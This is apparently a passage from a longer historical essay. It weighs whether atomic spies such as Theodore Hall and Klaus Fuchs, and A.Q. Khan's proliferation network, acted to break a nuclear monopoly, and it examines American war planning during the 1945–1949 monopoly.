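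Other insiders made the same argument during the war. In December 1944, according to a cable in Vassiliev's notes, David Greenglass told his wife that the managers at Los Alamos were openly trying to keep information from the Russians, and that the more left-wing staff resented it. He knew people there who thought the Soviet Union, as the main ally, should be told about the work. Clarence Hiskey had said something similar in March 1942, when he blurted out to a friend in New York that he was working on a radioactive bomb and that the Germans were far ahead. The friend, who turned out to be a Soviet source, said he hoped the Soviets knew. Hiskey said he hoped so too, and swore him to silence.

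Hiskey feared a German bomb, and so did Nunn May when he first made contact. Until Germany began to lose, an insider who feared that one power would get a decisive weapon first would naturally have had Germany in mind. Such an insider could help Moscow without thinking about what the Americans might do with a monopoly. Hall is unusual because he was already thinking about the world after the war.

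### Would they have armed any excluded power?

One way to test whether a spy wanted a balance of power is to ask whether the spy would have given the bomb to any country that the monopoly shut out. There were few chances to find out during the war, because Britain and Canada were partners in the project and Germany and Japan were enemies. The Soviet Union was the obvious recipient whether a spy wanted balance or wanted Moscow to win.

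In 1946, American law stopped the sharing of atomic secrets with Britain. Fuchs was by then at Harwell, the British atomic research laboratory. According to Perutz, he told the Russians that Britain was building its own bomb before even the Cabinet knew. A British bomb would also have ended the American monopoly, but telling Moscow about the plan did nothing to help Britain build one. The report helped only Moscow, so on this test Fuchs looks like an ordinary spy.

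Nunn May never faced such a choice, but he first contacted the Russians because he thought they were in danger, so his concern was for a particular country. Hall's answer to Kurnakov also fails the test. By 1997, though, Hall conceded that he had been mistaken about "the nature of the Soviet state" but still thought that his younger self "had the right end of the stick". Since he defended the leak even after losing faith in the recipient, he must have had another reason, which was to prevent a monopoly. He therefore passes the test in his later account, though he probably would not have passed it at nineteen.

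### Did they stop when the monopoly was ending?

Rupp spied long after both sides had nuclear weapons, so he was unlikely to have been trying to create a balance of power. Whether the atomic spies kept spying after the American monopoly ended could tell us about their motives too, but only if they still had access to secrets in 1949, when the Soviet Union first tested a bomb. This test can't be applied to Greenglass, who left the Army in 1946, or to Nunn May, whom the British arrested that year.

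Fuchs last handed over information in February or March 1949, about six months before the Soviet test. He then missed one meeting because he was ill and decided not to go to the next. The timing looks right for a man who believed that the job was nearly done, but he gave a different reason: he could no longer pass on information "without being sure I was doing right", and his doubts were about Soviet policy. He had also been giving less as those doubts grew. So what he handed over followed his opinion of the recipient, when a concern for balance would have made it follow how close the recipient was to a bomb. (Moscow was becoming cautious as well. In March 1949, after the FBI arrested another of its agents in New York, it ordered its officer in London to review how he met Fuchs.)

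Hall broke off contact with the Soviets late in 1949, soon after their first atomic test, according to The Guardian's obituary. His record fits the motive of preventing an American monopoly better than any other spy's. But the obituary attributes the break to his growing distaste for the military use of nuclear physics, which could have developed in any year, so the timing is evidence of a wish to prevent a monopoly but not proof.

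Fuchs also explained the principle of the hydrogen bomb to his Soviet contact in 1947, before anyone had built one. An insider who wanted to prevent a second American monopoly would have done the same, so the disclosure is consistent with wanting only a balance of power.

### Did they take money?

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded that money was not an important inducement for Fuchs or Nunn May. It reported that Nunn May's contacts made him take $500. Greenglass willingly took $850, beginning with $150 for his first delivery, and the committee thought money might have been "a distinct factor" for him. Shortly before his arrest, he received another $5,000 to escape to Russia through Mexico.

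Soviet files differ on whether Fuchs would accept money. A message of January 1944 in Vassiliev's notes says that he worked for ideological reasons without regular pay, but would not turn down a gift of money. A report by Alexander Feklissov, who met Fuchs in London after the war, says that he had refused help in the past. Feklissov still gave him £200 for his father and his sick brother. Fuchs returned half because he could not have explained having so much. Neither The Guardian's obituary of Hall nor The Independent's mentions any payment.

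Small payments are weak evidence of an agent's motives, because Soviet officers pressed token sums on their agents, partly, in the committee's view, so that they could blackmail them later. Refusing money is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Bertel Broda, a scientist on the British project in Cambridge, objected to any hint of payment and complained when his contacts gave him more than his expenses. But he was a long-standing communist who told a Soviet officer at their first meeting that he would work for the Soviets. His refusal shows that he was not greedy, but loyalty to Moscow explains it at least as well as concern for the balance of power.

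### Communists, or men who feared a monopoly?

Writers on the atomic spies disagree about which motive came first. Albright and Kunstel presented Hall largely through his own statements, and the journalist Dave Lindorff takes a similar view. In *The Un-Oppenheimer* (ScheerPost, 2024), Lindorff says that Hall decided, just before he turned nineteen, that only "another country" with the bomb could stop the United States from using it. This fairly summarizes what Hall said in the 1990s. In Kurnakov's report, however, Hall specifically wanted the Soviet Union to have the bomb.

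The official view in 1951 was that the atomic spies acted almost entirely because of communism. The Joint Committee adopted the finding of a Canadian royal commission that membership of communist organisations or sympathy with their ideas was "the primary force" behind the spying. It added some doubtful psychological explanations, such as that the spies had too little contact with the liberal arts. It generalised from Fuchs, Nunn May, Greenglass and Pontecorvo, and left out Hall, whose case fits its explanation least well.

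The historians Klehr and Haynes put more weight on the American Communist Party than Lindorff does. David Major, a former FBI counterintelligence officer, drew on Klehr's work when he told PBS that the party had been a "hunting ground" for Soviet intelligence. According to Major, the Venona decrypts reveal some 200 to 250 Americans who spied for Moscow, almost all of them communists.

Those numbers are a good reason to doubt any wartime spy who later claims to have cared only about peace, but they are less useful for explaining why a particular person spied. Major put the party's membership at 100,000 at most, so only about one member in 400 became a spy, and something besides membership must have distinguished the spies from the rest. Moscow also recruited through the party because it was convenient, which would fill the list with communists whatever their private reasons were.

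The Federation of American Scientists (1994) suggested that some of the spies may have been "communists, pure and simple", while others may have wanted "a prompt balance of terror" to prevent a nuclear war or a Western attack on Russia. It wrote this a year before the first Venona translations named Hall, so it was guessing about people it could not identify.

Hall's case partly supports the guess, but he belongs in both groups. His two motives were hardly separate, because his politics led him both to trust Moscow and to fear an American monopoly. He expected capitalism to produce another depression, and the depression to produce American fascism. Of the spies whose reasons are on record, he is the only one who clearly wanted to prevent that monopoly when he began. In 1944 he wanted to prevent it on behalf of a country he admired, and there is no good evidence that he would have done the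 same for a country he didn't admire.

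## The A.Q. Khan network and the claim to be ending a nuclear monopoly

The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan gave a technology for making bomb material first to Pakistan, then to Iran, North Korea and Libya. In the Washington Examiner's *Q&A With A.Q. Khan* (2009), an interview from the Swiss weekly Die Weltwoche, the interviewer reminded Khan that he had said the world condemned him partly because he "broke the monopoly of the West". Khan said he still stood by this. On the face of it, he has a better claim than Theodore Hall to have opposed monopoly as such, because Hall helped only a country he admired, while Khan's network supplied three foreign governments with little in common and made an offer to at least one more.

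### Centrifuges for Pakistan

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and Khan's speciality was enrichment. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to raise the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The same process makes fuel for power stations and, if carried much further, material for weapons. In the early 1970s, Khan worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a consortium of several European countries that was introducing a new centrifuge. According to the journalist Corera's *Shopping for Bombs* (2006), Khan's job was to translate documents, including some about the new machine.

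India defeated Pakistan in a 1971 war, and East Pakistan became Bangladesh. After India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering to help. They met that December. In Corera's account, Khan then returned to the Netherlands as a spy, and a year later he moved home with Urenco's designs, knowing which firms made the parts.

Khan denied stealing anything. He told Die Weltwoche that the only Dutch case against him concerned two letters in which he had asked former colleagues for information, and that this information had been public for decades. But an inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, later saw centrifuges that Iran had built with help from Khan's network. The inspector had worked at Urenco in the 1970s and found the centrifuges identical, to the millimetre, to models he remembered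 from there, which is hard to explain if Khan left the Netherlands with only general expertise.

In 1976 Bhutto gave Khan control of Pakistan's enrichment programme. Khan said his laboratory was producing enough highly enriched uranium for weapons by early 1983. Corera thinks Pakistan effectively had the bomb from the late 1980s, but it first tested one in May 1998, after India had tested again earlier that month.

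### The foreign buyers

Khan began looking for customers abroad almost as soon as his laboratory succeeded. *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan*, a magazine investigation (Pollack 2012), dates the first known approach to January 1984, when Khan met Libyan officials. The Libyans decided the technology was too difficult for them.

Iran was the network's first customer. At a meeting in Dubai in 1987, Iranian officials paid about $3 million for a set of designs. Khan was not there, and Corera says he received less than a quarter of the money because European businessmen largely ran the deal. Iran bought centrifuges and parts in a larger deal in 1993 or 1994, and its contacts with the network lasted until 1999. The number of machines it received is uncertain. Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, Iran's president from 1989 to 1997, spoke of 4,000 second-hand centrifuges, according to Middle East Eye's *'Islamic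 bomb'*.

In the mid-1990s Khan's laboratory received ballistic missiles from North Korea, and Khan later admitted sending North Korea centrifuges and other equipment as part of the payment.

Libya placed the largest order. In 1997 Khan agreed to provide a complete enrichment plant with 10,000 new centrifuges. The network also gave the Libyans instructions for building a nuclear warhead. According to Time, these were an unexpected gift, and Khan described them only as "some information that will be useful for you in the future".

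An attempted sale to Iraq failed. In 1990, shortly after the invasion of Kuwait, an intermediary told an Iraqi official that Khan could supply a bomb in about three years for $150 million. The Iraqis apparently suspected a trap by Western intelligence, and the Gulf War interrupted their discussions.

The network collapsed in 2003. That autumn, British and American intelligence had a ship stopped in the Mediterranean that was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. On 19 December, Libya announced it was giving up its weapons programme. On 4 February 2004, Khan confessed on Pakistani television and took sole responsibility. General Pervez Musharraf, then president, pardoned him the next day but kept him under house arrest. Khan died in 2021.

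### Khan's own explanation

Khan objected above all to what he called double standards. He asked Die Weltwoche why Israel could have nuclear weapons when its neighbours could not. He argued that Israel would not have occupied Arab land for forty years if Libya and Iran had had them. He also said that Pakistan's success had ended the West's "ability to blackmail us". Hall had feared blackmail too, so their arguments on this point were almost the same.

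Religion was part of the argument too. A Libyan source told Time that Khan had said, "We Muslims have to be strong and equal to any other country". The quote is second-hand and Khan was speaking to a customer, but he said similar things in public. In August 2009 he told a Pakistani television interviewer that Iran's nuclear capability "will neutralize Israel's power", according to Physics Today's *Khan cites help given to Iran* (2009).

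That remark is the closest Khan came to a plain argument from balance, but he made it 22 years after the first Iranian deal. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA when the network collapsed, believed Khan had such a motive. He thought Khan saw himself as having neutralised India's programme and was trying to do the same to Israel's.

By 2012 Khan was saying that he had acted "upon instructions from authorities" and had no regrets (Henderson, 2012, *A.Q. Khan Speaks to Foreign Policy*). He asked whether France regretted helping Israel, or Russia regretted helping China and North Korea. Those were acts of governments, so the comparison helps Khan only if his own government was behind the sales.

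Khan is an unreliable witness, even about his own words. The Pakistani officials who drafted his confession wanted him to admit an "error of judgement", but he told Die Weltwoche that he replaced the phrase with "in good faith". The confession Pollack quotes contains both phrases.

### The suppliers

The businessmen who supplied Khan's parts had their own versions of his argument. The journalist Steve Coll interviewed several of them for the New Yorker, and *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network* (Perkovich, 2006) discusses what they told him. Peter Griffin, a British supplier, recalled customs investigators asking how he could help Pakistan get the bomb. He said he had answered that the world was more secure "if everybody's got a big stick" than if only a couple of people had one. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz defended a more careful form of this view, which his colleague Scott Sagan disputed.

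Daniel Geiges, a Swiss engineer living in South Africa, allegedly worked on the Libyan order. He calculated that the machines he had in mind could make enough material for about one bomb a year, so Libya would have needed "about two hundred years to catch up with the Israelis". Two hundred bombs was also the upper estimate that scientists drew from Vanunu's evidence in 1986. But Geiges was talking about parity, and Libya's first bomb would have ended Israel's regional monopoly. His calculation is an argument that the sale did little harm and doesn't provide a reason to make it.

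It was not Geiges's reason at the time either. He had been manufacturing for two years before he realised the customers must be in the Middle East. He told Coll that he had been three years from retirement and might have lost his job and part of his pension if he had gone to the authorities. Perkovich concludes that greed was the suppliers' main motive and that they used the inequality between nuclear haves and have-nots to excuse what they would have done anyway. David Albright, who wrote a history of the network, also describes the European engineers and businessmen around Khan as men out to get rich.

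### Money, pride and the generals

Khan insisted in 2009 that he had "never SOLD anything to anyone". But shortly after Musharraf took power in 1999, Pakistani investigators had found that Khan owned several expensive houses and had $8 million in bank accounts in Pakistan, Dubai and Switzerland. They also suspected him of taking kickbacks from suppliers to Pakistan's own programme.

Corera thinks Khan wanted to break the exclusive club of nuclear states, which he had come to hate in the late 1970s, when Western governments tried to stop Pakistan's programme. The resentment was surely real, since Khan expressed it for decades. Corera also argues that greed does not explain Khan's sales to other countries, because he could have become very rich from kickbacks alone, without the risk of selling abroad. This argument is weak, because plenty of rich people take risks to become richer.

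Pollack thinks that Khan mainly wanted admiration. Khan's website listed 63 gold medals from 1984 to 2003 and the public buildings named after him. He founded a private university and paid to restore a Muslim conqueror's tomb. According to a Pakistani summary of his interrogation, some of the money from Iran went to his social and educational projects. On this reading, Khan wanted money to buy respect, so greed and pride are compatible explanations.

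Pride also helps explain the deal with North Korea. Khan's long-standing rival was the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, which worked on its own route to the bomb. Krepon (2012), in *The Battle of the Khans*, says Khan found it hard to work under the commission's head "or anybody else". In the 1990s Khan's laboratory and the commission competed to develop missiles, and the commission had Chinese help. Corera believes Khan traded nuclear secrets for North Korean missiles partly to win that contest.

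Khan's low opinion of his customers is the most damaging evidence against the idea that he was motivated by equality. In a statement to the Pakistani authorities in 2004, he wrote that he had never seriously believed that the Iranians and Libyans "were capable of mastering this technology". He had a reason to tell investigators this, since it made the sales look harmless. But Scott Kemp, a centrifuge expert at Princeton, told Pollack that the network had knowingly sold some customers incomplete drawings and broken parts. If Khan had wanted Iran to neutralise Israel, he would have sent machines that worked.

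The hardest question is how much the Pakistani state was involved. On 10 December 2003, after arrests at his laboratory had made the news, Khan wrote a letter for his wife to use if the government turned on him. He wrote that a general had asked him and a colleague to give drawings and components to the Iranians, "probably with the blessings" of the prime minister, Benazir Bhutto, and General Aslam Beg. He also wrote that another general had taken $3 million from the North Koreans through him and told him to hand over drawings and machines. In the margin, he added that someone "must have got money" ($1 million) for the Iranian material. Pollack reads this as an admission by Khan, but the sentence has no subject and follows the name of an intermediary, so Khan may have meant the intermediary.

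Khan wrote the letter two months before he took the blame on television, so his claim to have followed orders predates that appearance. It was still a defence prepared for the press, since he told his wife which journalists to contact. His guess about Benazir Bhutto's role in the Iran deal seems to be wrong. She took office only at the end of 1988, after the deal was made in Dubai, and according to Middle East Eye her generals told her nothing. She learned of the arrangement in Tehran in 1989, when Rafsanjani asked her to reaffirm it.

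In 2011 the Washington Post published a second document, a letter dated July 1998 and apparently sent to Khan by a senior North Korean official. It refers to North Korean payments to two high-ranking Pakistani officers. The payments remain an allegation, and there is reason to suspect the letter because Khan supplied it. A specialist writing anonymously in Arms Control Wonk's *Memo from Jon Byong Ho* (2011) judged it authentic because parts of it hurt Khan's case. In the letter, the official treats Khan as the man in charge and complains that Pakistan's military intelligence service, the ISI, is interfering with the trade.

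The same specialist thought the payments looked like bribes to individuals, because they were made partly in diamonds and rubies. If they were bribes, they do not show that the state ordered the sale, since an officer who takes a bribe to let technology leave the country is helping with an unauthorised transfer.

Pakistan still officially maintains that Khan acted without authorisation. Musharraf told The Washington Times (2010) that the "massive network" for buying parts had belonged to the government and its intelligence services, but that he had not known about the sales to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Henderson told the same newspaper he had always found it hard to believe that the military did not know. Corera agrees that the ISI knew, since it wrote its first reports on Khan in the late 1980s, but he points out that knowing is different from giving him orders.

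Hassan Abbas, in an extract from his book *Pakistan's Nuclear Bomb* on Quartz, treats each deal separately:

- Khan's first dealings with Iran followed instructions from General Zia-ul-Haq, Pakistan's military ruler at the time. The second deal, in the 1990s, came after relations with Iran had soured, and the profits of Khan and his suppliers drove it.
- The first exchange with North Korea gave Pakistan missiles that it badly needed. Khan probably continued it on his own, though the evidence is thin.
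- Khan's network supplied Libya independently of the state.

This account fits the evidence better than the view that Khan acted alone or the view that he only followed orders. It would explain why Rafsanjani remembered an agreement with Pakistan, and why Khan seems to have been hiding the Libyan order. Albright told Pollack that Khan had to have the Libyan centrifuges made abroad because people would have noticed if his own laboratory had made 10,000 of them. Khan would have had less reason to worry about being noticed if he had been acting on the army's orders.

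### Was any of it a balance-motivated leak?

In the 1970s Khan met most of the definition. He was an insider at Urenco's contractor, he had no permission to share the designs, and the designs counted as a capability. He also wanted to stop India from being the only country in South Asia with the bomb. But he was spying to help his own country, and his success happened to create a balance. Nothing in his record suggests that he would have sent the designs to India if Pakistan had tested first.

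General Beg, who became army chief in August 1988, believed that the spread of nuclear weapons would produce a world with several centres of power, which would suit Pakistan better than American domination. He argued for a balance of power more clearly than Khan usually did. But if Zia and Beg approved the first Iranian deal, it was secret government policy rather than a leak from Pakistan, though Urenco never agreed to any of it. The later sales that Khan most probably made without permission, to Libya and to Iran in the 1990s, look the most commercial.

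Khan's sales also did not balance any single rivalry. Iran's enemy in 1987 was Iraq, and three years later Khan's intermediary made his offer to Iraq. North Korea's main rivals were South Korea and the United States, and helping it did nothing for the equality of Muslims. Iran, Libya and North Korea did share an enemy in the United States, but the West had not had a nuclear monopoly since the Soviet test of 1949. Khan was objecting to a small group of states keeping nuclear weapons to themselves, an objection that would have justified supplying every state without them. Hall's reason for leaking, by contrast, no longer applied once the Soviet Union had the bomb.

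Pollack suspects that India was also a customer of the network. Only Iran, North Korea and India are known to use centrifuges similar to Pakistan's, and one of Khan's suppliers sold specialised equipment to India from the late 1980s. If Khan knowingly armed the country he had gone home to oppose, he cannot have cared much about either balance or loyalty. But this is the weakest part of Pollack's account, because the supplier could have sold to India on his own. Corera, who also looked at the businessmen's Indian connections, did not think the Khan network was India's source.

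### When a recipient becomes a supplier

Urenco lost its designs to Pakistan, and within about 25 years they had spread from there to at least three more countries. An American official quoted by Middle East Eye said that Khan had built up Pakistan's arsenal and then "reverse[d] the flow".

Other recipients also became suppliers. In his 2003 letter, Khan wrote that China had given Pakistan drawings of a nuclear weapon and 50 kilograms of enriched uranium. A Chinese weapon design later reached Libya through the network, according to a summary in Arms Control Wonk's *The A.Q. Khan network*. Khan also wrote that Pakistan had built a centrifuge plant in China, so Urenco's technology may have gone from Pakistan to China. North Korea, which had bought from Khan, shipped uranium to Libya for his project there, in a deal he arranged.

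Some of the chain may go back further. Khan mentioned that Russia had helped China, and Russia's first bomb copied the design that Fuchs and Hall had leaked. It would be unfair to blame Fuchs and Hall for Libya's warhead drawings, since the Soviet Union would have built a bomb eventually and each later government made its own choice. But Hall, who chose to help Moscow, had no say in Moscow's decision to help China, which shows how little control a leaker has over where the technology goes next.

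A leak to one rival government could spread the technology to several new holders, including some that would never have built a weapon alone. The recipient also has reasons to pass the technology on that are unrelated to the leaker's aims. Pakistan needed missiles, Khan wanted money and prestige, and his suppliers wanted new customers.

Corera reports that members of the network began copying the centrifuge designs onto CDs in 2002, and nobody knows where all the CDs went. Inspectors also found records of shipments from the Malaysian factory that they could not match to anything they recovered.

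### What became of the buyers

Libya never built a weapon. After the ship was stopped, the Libyans let British and American teams into their nuclear sites and then publicly gave up the programme. Rebels overthrew Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, with the help of NATO air strikes in 2011.

North Korea is the only one of the three foreign buyers to have nuclear weapons, which it tested six times between 2006 and 2017. Khan was not mainly responsible for these weapons, because North Korea had its own plutonium programme. He told investigators that, given this programme, selling the country enrichment technology did no harm. But enrichment gave North Korea a second source of bomb material. In late 2010 it showed American visitors what appeared to be a working centrifuge plant, with machines that resembled Pakistan's.

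Iran built its enrichment programme on the Urenco design that Khan had taken to Pakistan. It accepted tight limits in a 2015 agreement, but the United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium far beyond the limits. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, not far below the 90 per cent needed for a bomb. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that month. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants then known to be operating.

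The two countries attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a war. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but there was still no settlement in mid-November. IAEA inspectors could not say where the enriched uranium was or what condition it was in, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the agency was also worried about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran had declared in 2025 but had not let it inspect. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, had said in October that he saw no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged sites, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, but this is limited reassurance because his inspectors were shut out of them.

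Khan would probably have said that these histories proved him right. In a 2011 article quoted by Dawn, he wrote that "no nuclear-capable country has been subjected to aggression or occupied", and that nuclear weapons would have saved Iraq and Libya. The claim is too strong, because Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, thirty years after Britain's first nuclear test. Still, North Korea is the only one of his three foreign customers that built a bomb, and the only one that has not been bombed since dealing with him. Iran had his technology for more than thirty years without building a weapon, and its enemies cited its nuclear programme as their reason for attacking.

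## First premise: one power's monopoly is dangerous

A government that alone has a decisive weapon can attack without fearing the same in return. It can also get what it wants by threatening to attack, or use its advantage to stop anyone else from acquiring the weapon, which would make the monopoly permanent. In a *Chatter* podcast episode about Theodore Hall, Harris and James (2023) say he feared global tyranny. A government's good intentions only partly address the danger, because the weapon outlasts the government that built it. Franklin Roosevelt was president when Hall first approached Soviet intelligence in October 1944, but by the time of the Trinity test he had died and Harry Truman had replaced him.

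A monopoly may be most dangerous when it is about to end. Its holder can attack safely this year but perhaps not next year, so leaders who would not otherwise want a war may decide to fight while they still have the advantage. Strategists call this a preventive war, as distinct from a pre-emptive attack, which responds to signs that the enemy is about to strike. American officers of the 1940s did not always distinguish between the two.

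The United States has held the only nuclear monopoly so far, from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use the weapons again after Nagasaki. How much this counts against the premise depends on why the country held back.

### A small arsenal

During the American nuclear monopoly, hardly anyone knew how many bombs the country had. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, asked whether the United States had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. He said that only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew.

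The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* now gives the official stockpile figures. Gartner's series in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* is higher in every year.

| Year | Bombs built (Department of Energy) | Stockpile (Department of Energy) | Stockpile (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 4 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 43 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 123 | 170 | 235 |
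| 1950 | 264 | 299 | 369 |

The department's figures are probably better. The department inherited the work of the agency that made the bombs, and its totals follow exactly from its own counts of weapons built and retired. The arsenal was tiny until 1948 by either set of figures.

The American stockpile stayed small partly because Truman did not want a bigger one. According to an extract from Kaplan's *The Bomb* on the Barnes & Noble website, he decided soon after Hiroshima to build no more bombs, although the official figures show eleven new ones over the next two years. In early 1947 the stockpile probably contained parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled.

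### The war plans

American officers started planning for a war with the Soviet Union long before they had the atomic bombs to fight one. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000), an article by a US Army major who had taught history at West Point, is the main account. In October 1945 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, approved a report that proposed using the bomb against industrial areas and "centers of population".

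The first war plan, Pincher, went through four drafts between April and June 1946. Bombers would fly from Britain, Egypt and India to destroy Soviet transport, oil and arms factories, while the navy blockaded Soviet ports and the country mobilised for an invasion. The Joint Chiefs never approved Pincher, but in November 1947 they approved a successor, Broiler, with similar targets. The planners of Crankshaft, which followed in 1948, considered bombing civilians to break the Soviet will to fight, but decided against it because they did not know whether it would work.

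In 1948 the Joint Chiefs set up a committee to find out how much an atomic offensive would achieve. The committee's Harmon Report of May 1949 concluded that attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but would not defeat the country and might make its people more willing to fight.

The next plan, Offtackle, took account of this. According to the historian David Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, the planners expected the Soviet Union to begin the war with offensives in Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. They thought bombing would not stop these offensives, and that the Western Allies would lose most of Europe and have to fight their way back from Britain and North Africa, much as they had against Germany. The Joint Chiefs approved Offtackle in December 1949, four months after the first Soviet test.

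### Officers who wanted to strike first

Some American officers wanted the United States to start the war. Ralph Ofstie, an admiral, argued for a preventive nuclear war in a secret memorandum of April 1948. He had recently served on a board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini. In its December 1947 final report, the board called for new "attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression", so that American forces could attack before an enemy did serious damage.

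The Joint Chiefs sent this report to Truman with brackets around the passages on preventive war so that he would consider them carefully. They did not argue against such a change, but told him it was a political decision for him to make. Truman never made the change, and he wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns that Truman's memoirs may not be a reliable guide to his thinking at the time, because in them he read the later idea of deterrence back into these years. That is fair, but Truman's conduct as president was consistent with what he wrote.

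Gentile uses "preventive war" for almost any proposal to strike first. Some of his evidence, including parts of the Bikini report, seems closer to pre-emption, since the board was worried about an enemy preparing a surprise attack. Ofstie's memorandum and three men who spoke up in 1950 went further than pre-emption.

That April, George Kenney, an Air Force general, wrote to his chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, that a state of war already existed and that the United States should "take the offensive as soon as possible". Burr (2007), who edited the letter for publication, doubts that it had much influence, because Vandenberg had already removed Kenney from command of the bomber force. In August, Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The government disowned the speech. Soon afterwards,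 Orvil Anderson, the general in charge of the Air War College, told an interviewer that he could break up Russia's "five a-bomb nests in a week" if given the order, and Vandenberg dismissed him.

All three men made these remarks after the Soviet test. A rival with a few bombs seems to have alarmed them more than one with none, so the end of the monopoly did not immediately remove the temptation to attack. Gentile quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who wrote that preventive war had been a live issue before 1950 for "a very small but earnest minority" of Americans.

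President Kennedy and his advisers revived the idea in the early 1960s, when they considered attacking the nuclear facilities of another rival, China, as it got closer to building a bomb. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, studied the possibility in April 1964 and advised against it, partly because the Soviet Union might join the fighting and partly because China might attack Taiwan.

### Why there was no attack

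The United States had only nine bombs in 1946, too few to destroy the Soviet Union. That shortage adequately explains its restraint in the first two or three years of its monopoly, but explains its restraint in 1949 less well.

Getting the bombs to their targets was also difficult. The Strategic Air Command, which flew the American bombers, did not yet have planes that could reach Soviet targets from the United States, so Offtackle depended on overseas bases, mainly in Britain. An American president who wanted to attack would have needed British help, or at least permission to use British airfields. At an Air Force conference in April 1950, the command's briefers listed other weaknesses, such as poor intelligence and electronics that the Soviet Union might be able to jam. They did not know where the main Soviet nuclear sites were, so Anderson's promise to destroy those sites in a week looks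 like bluster.

The Soviet army was a bigger obstacle. American planners thought it could overrun much of Western Europe, and Vandenberg asked what good it would do to destroy Russian industry if that happened. The premise is strongest when the holder of a monopoly fears no retaliation. The United States in the 1940s did fear it, because the Soviet Union could have taken Paris even though it could not bomb Washington. Holloway describes the bomb as a counterweight to Soviet military power in Europe. On this view, the bomb and the huge Soviet army already roughly balanced each other, so the American monopoly on the bomb did not amount to a monopoly on power.

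The last reason was that many Americans believed their country should never strike first. Advocates of preventive war knew this, so they often spoke cryptically. Gentile thinks this ideal helped keep preventive war from becoming official policy, along with doubts about what would justify it, such as whether hostile Soviet speeches were enough.

It is hard to say which reason mattered most, because they all applied at once. One of them, the scarcity of bombs, had ended by 1950, while the Soviet army was still in Europe and Truman was still president.

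### Threats without an attack

Hall had feared the Americans would blackmail the Soviet Union at the peace conference. The closest test of that fear came in September 1945, when the foreign ministers of the victorious powers met in London to discuss the postwar settlement. According to Holloway, the Americans hoped the bomb would make Moscow more willing to compromise, but the Soviet delegation was stubborn. Stalin feared that any concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure. He called his policy "tenacity and steadfastness".

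According to Holloway, Truman never made an explicit nuclear threat against the Soviet Union. He came closest in July 1948, when he sent B-29 bombers to Europe after Soviet forces had blocked the land routes to West Berlin. The planes had not been modified to carry atomic bombs, but he meant them as a signal that the United States would defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons if necessary. The blockade continued for another ten months.

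So the blackmail that Hall feared either did not happen or did not work. Holloway thinks the bomb did influence Soviet policy, making Moscow more cautious but also less willing to compromise, and that it made relations more tense than they would otherwise have been. The bomb also gave American leaders the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, which used their nuclear advantage for defense rather than for the blackmail Hall feared.

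Stalin's stubbornness is limited evidence about coercion in general. He had a large army in the middle of Europe. Two weeks after Hiroshima he ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, so he could expect the American advantage to be temporary. A weaker country with no prospect of a bomb might have given way.

### Lindorff's claim that the spies prevented an attack

The journalist Dave Lindorff has made the most ambitious case for Hall. In a passage quoted in the Kirkus review of *Spy for No Country*, he writes that Hall's spying probably prevented "a genocidal nuclear attack against the Soviet people in the early 1950s". The reviewer thought readers might find the claim that Hall saved the world overstated.

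The most detailed account of Lindorff's evidence is an admirer's article in CovertAction Magazine, *Ted Hall Helped the Soviet Union to Counterbalance the U.S. Monopoly*. It begins with a policy paper, JCS 1496, which it says the Joint Chiefs approved on 19 July 1945, three days after the Trinity test, and which allowed for striking the first blow in a nuclear war. It then lists eight war plans, from Pincher to Dropshot. It cites a book by Michio Kaku and Daniel Axelrod for the claim that the military wanted 400 bombs by January 1953, so that at least 100 would reach their targets and destroy the Soviet Union as a nation. Kaku and Axelrod also describe "A-Day", the last date on which the United States could attack without risking direct retaliation, which the National Security Council put in 1954. In Lindorff's view, the Soviet test of August 1949 came before the Americans had built the arsenal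 they needed.

If Lindorff is right, the United States was waiting to attack until it had enough bombs. That would answer the obvious objection that it had four years in which to do so and did not.

But several of Lindorff's documents do not support that conclusion. If a first strike had been settled policy since July 1945, the Joint Chiefs would hardly have needed to ask Truman to consider one after the Bikini report of December 1947. Offtackle was a plan for a war that Moscow would start. Lindorff also cites a declassified Air Force target list of more than 1,200 cities, but it dates from 1956, seven years after the monopoly ended.

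His production figures are also unreliable. He told Jackson (2024), in *A monopoly on the bomb would be a catastrophe for the world*, that the United States was making a hundred bombs a month by 1948. A few months earlier he had told ScheerPost it was a hundred a year. The Department of Energy counts 43 for all of 1948.

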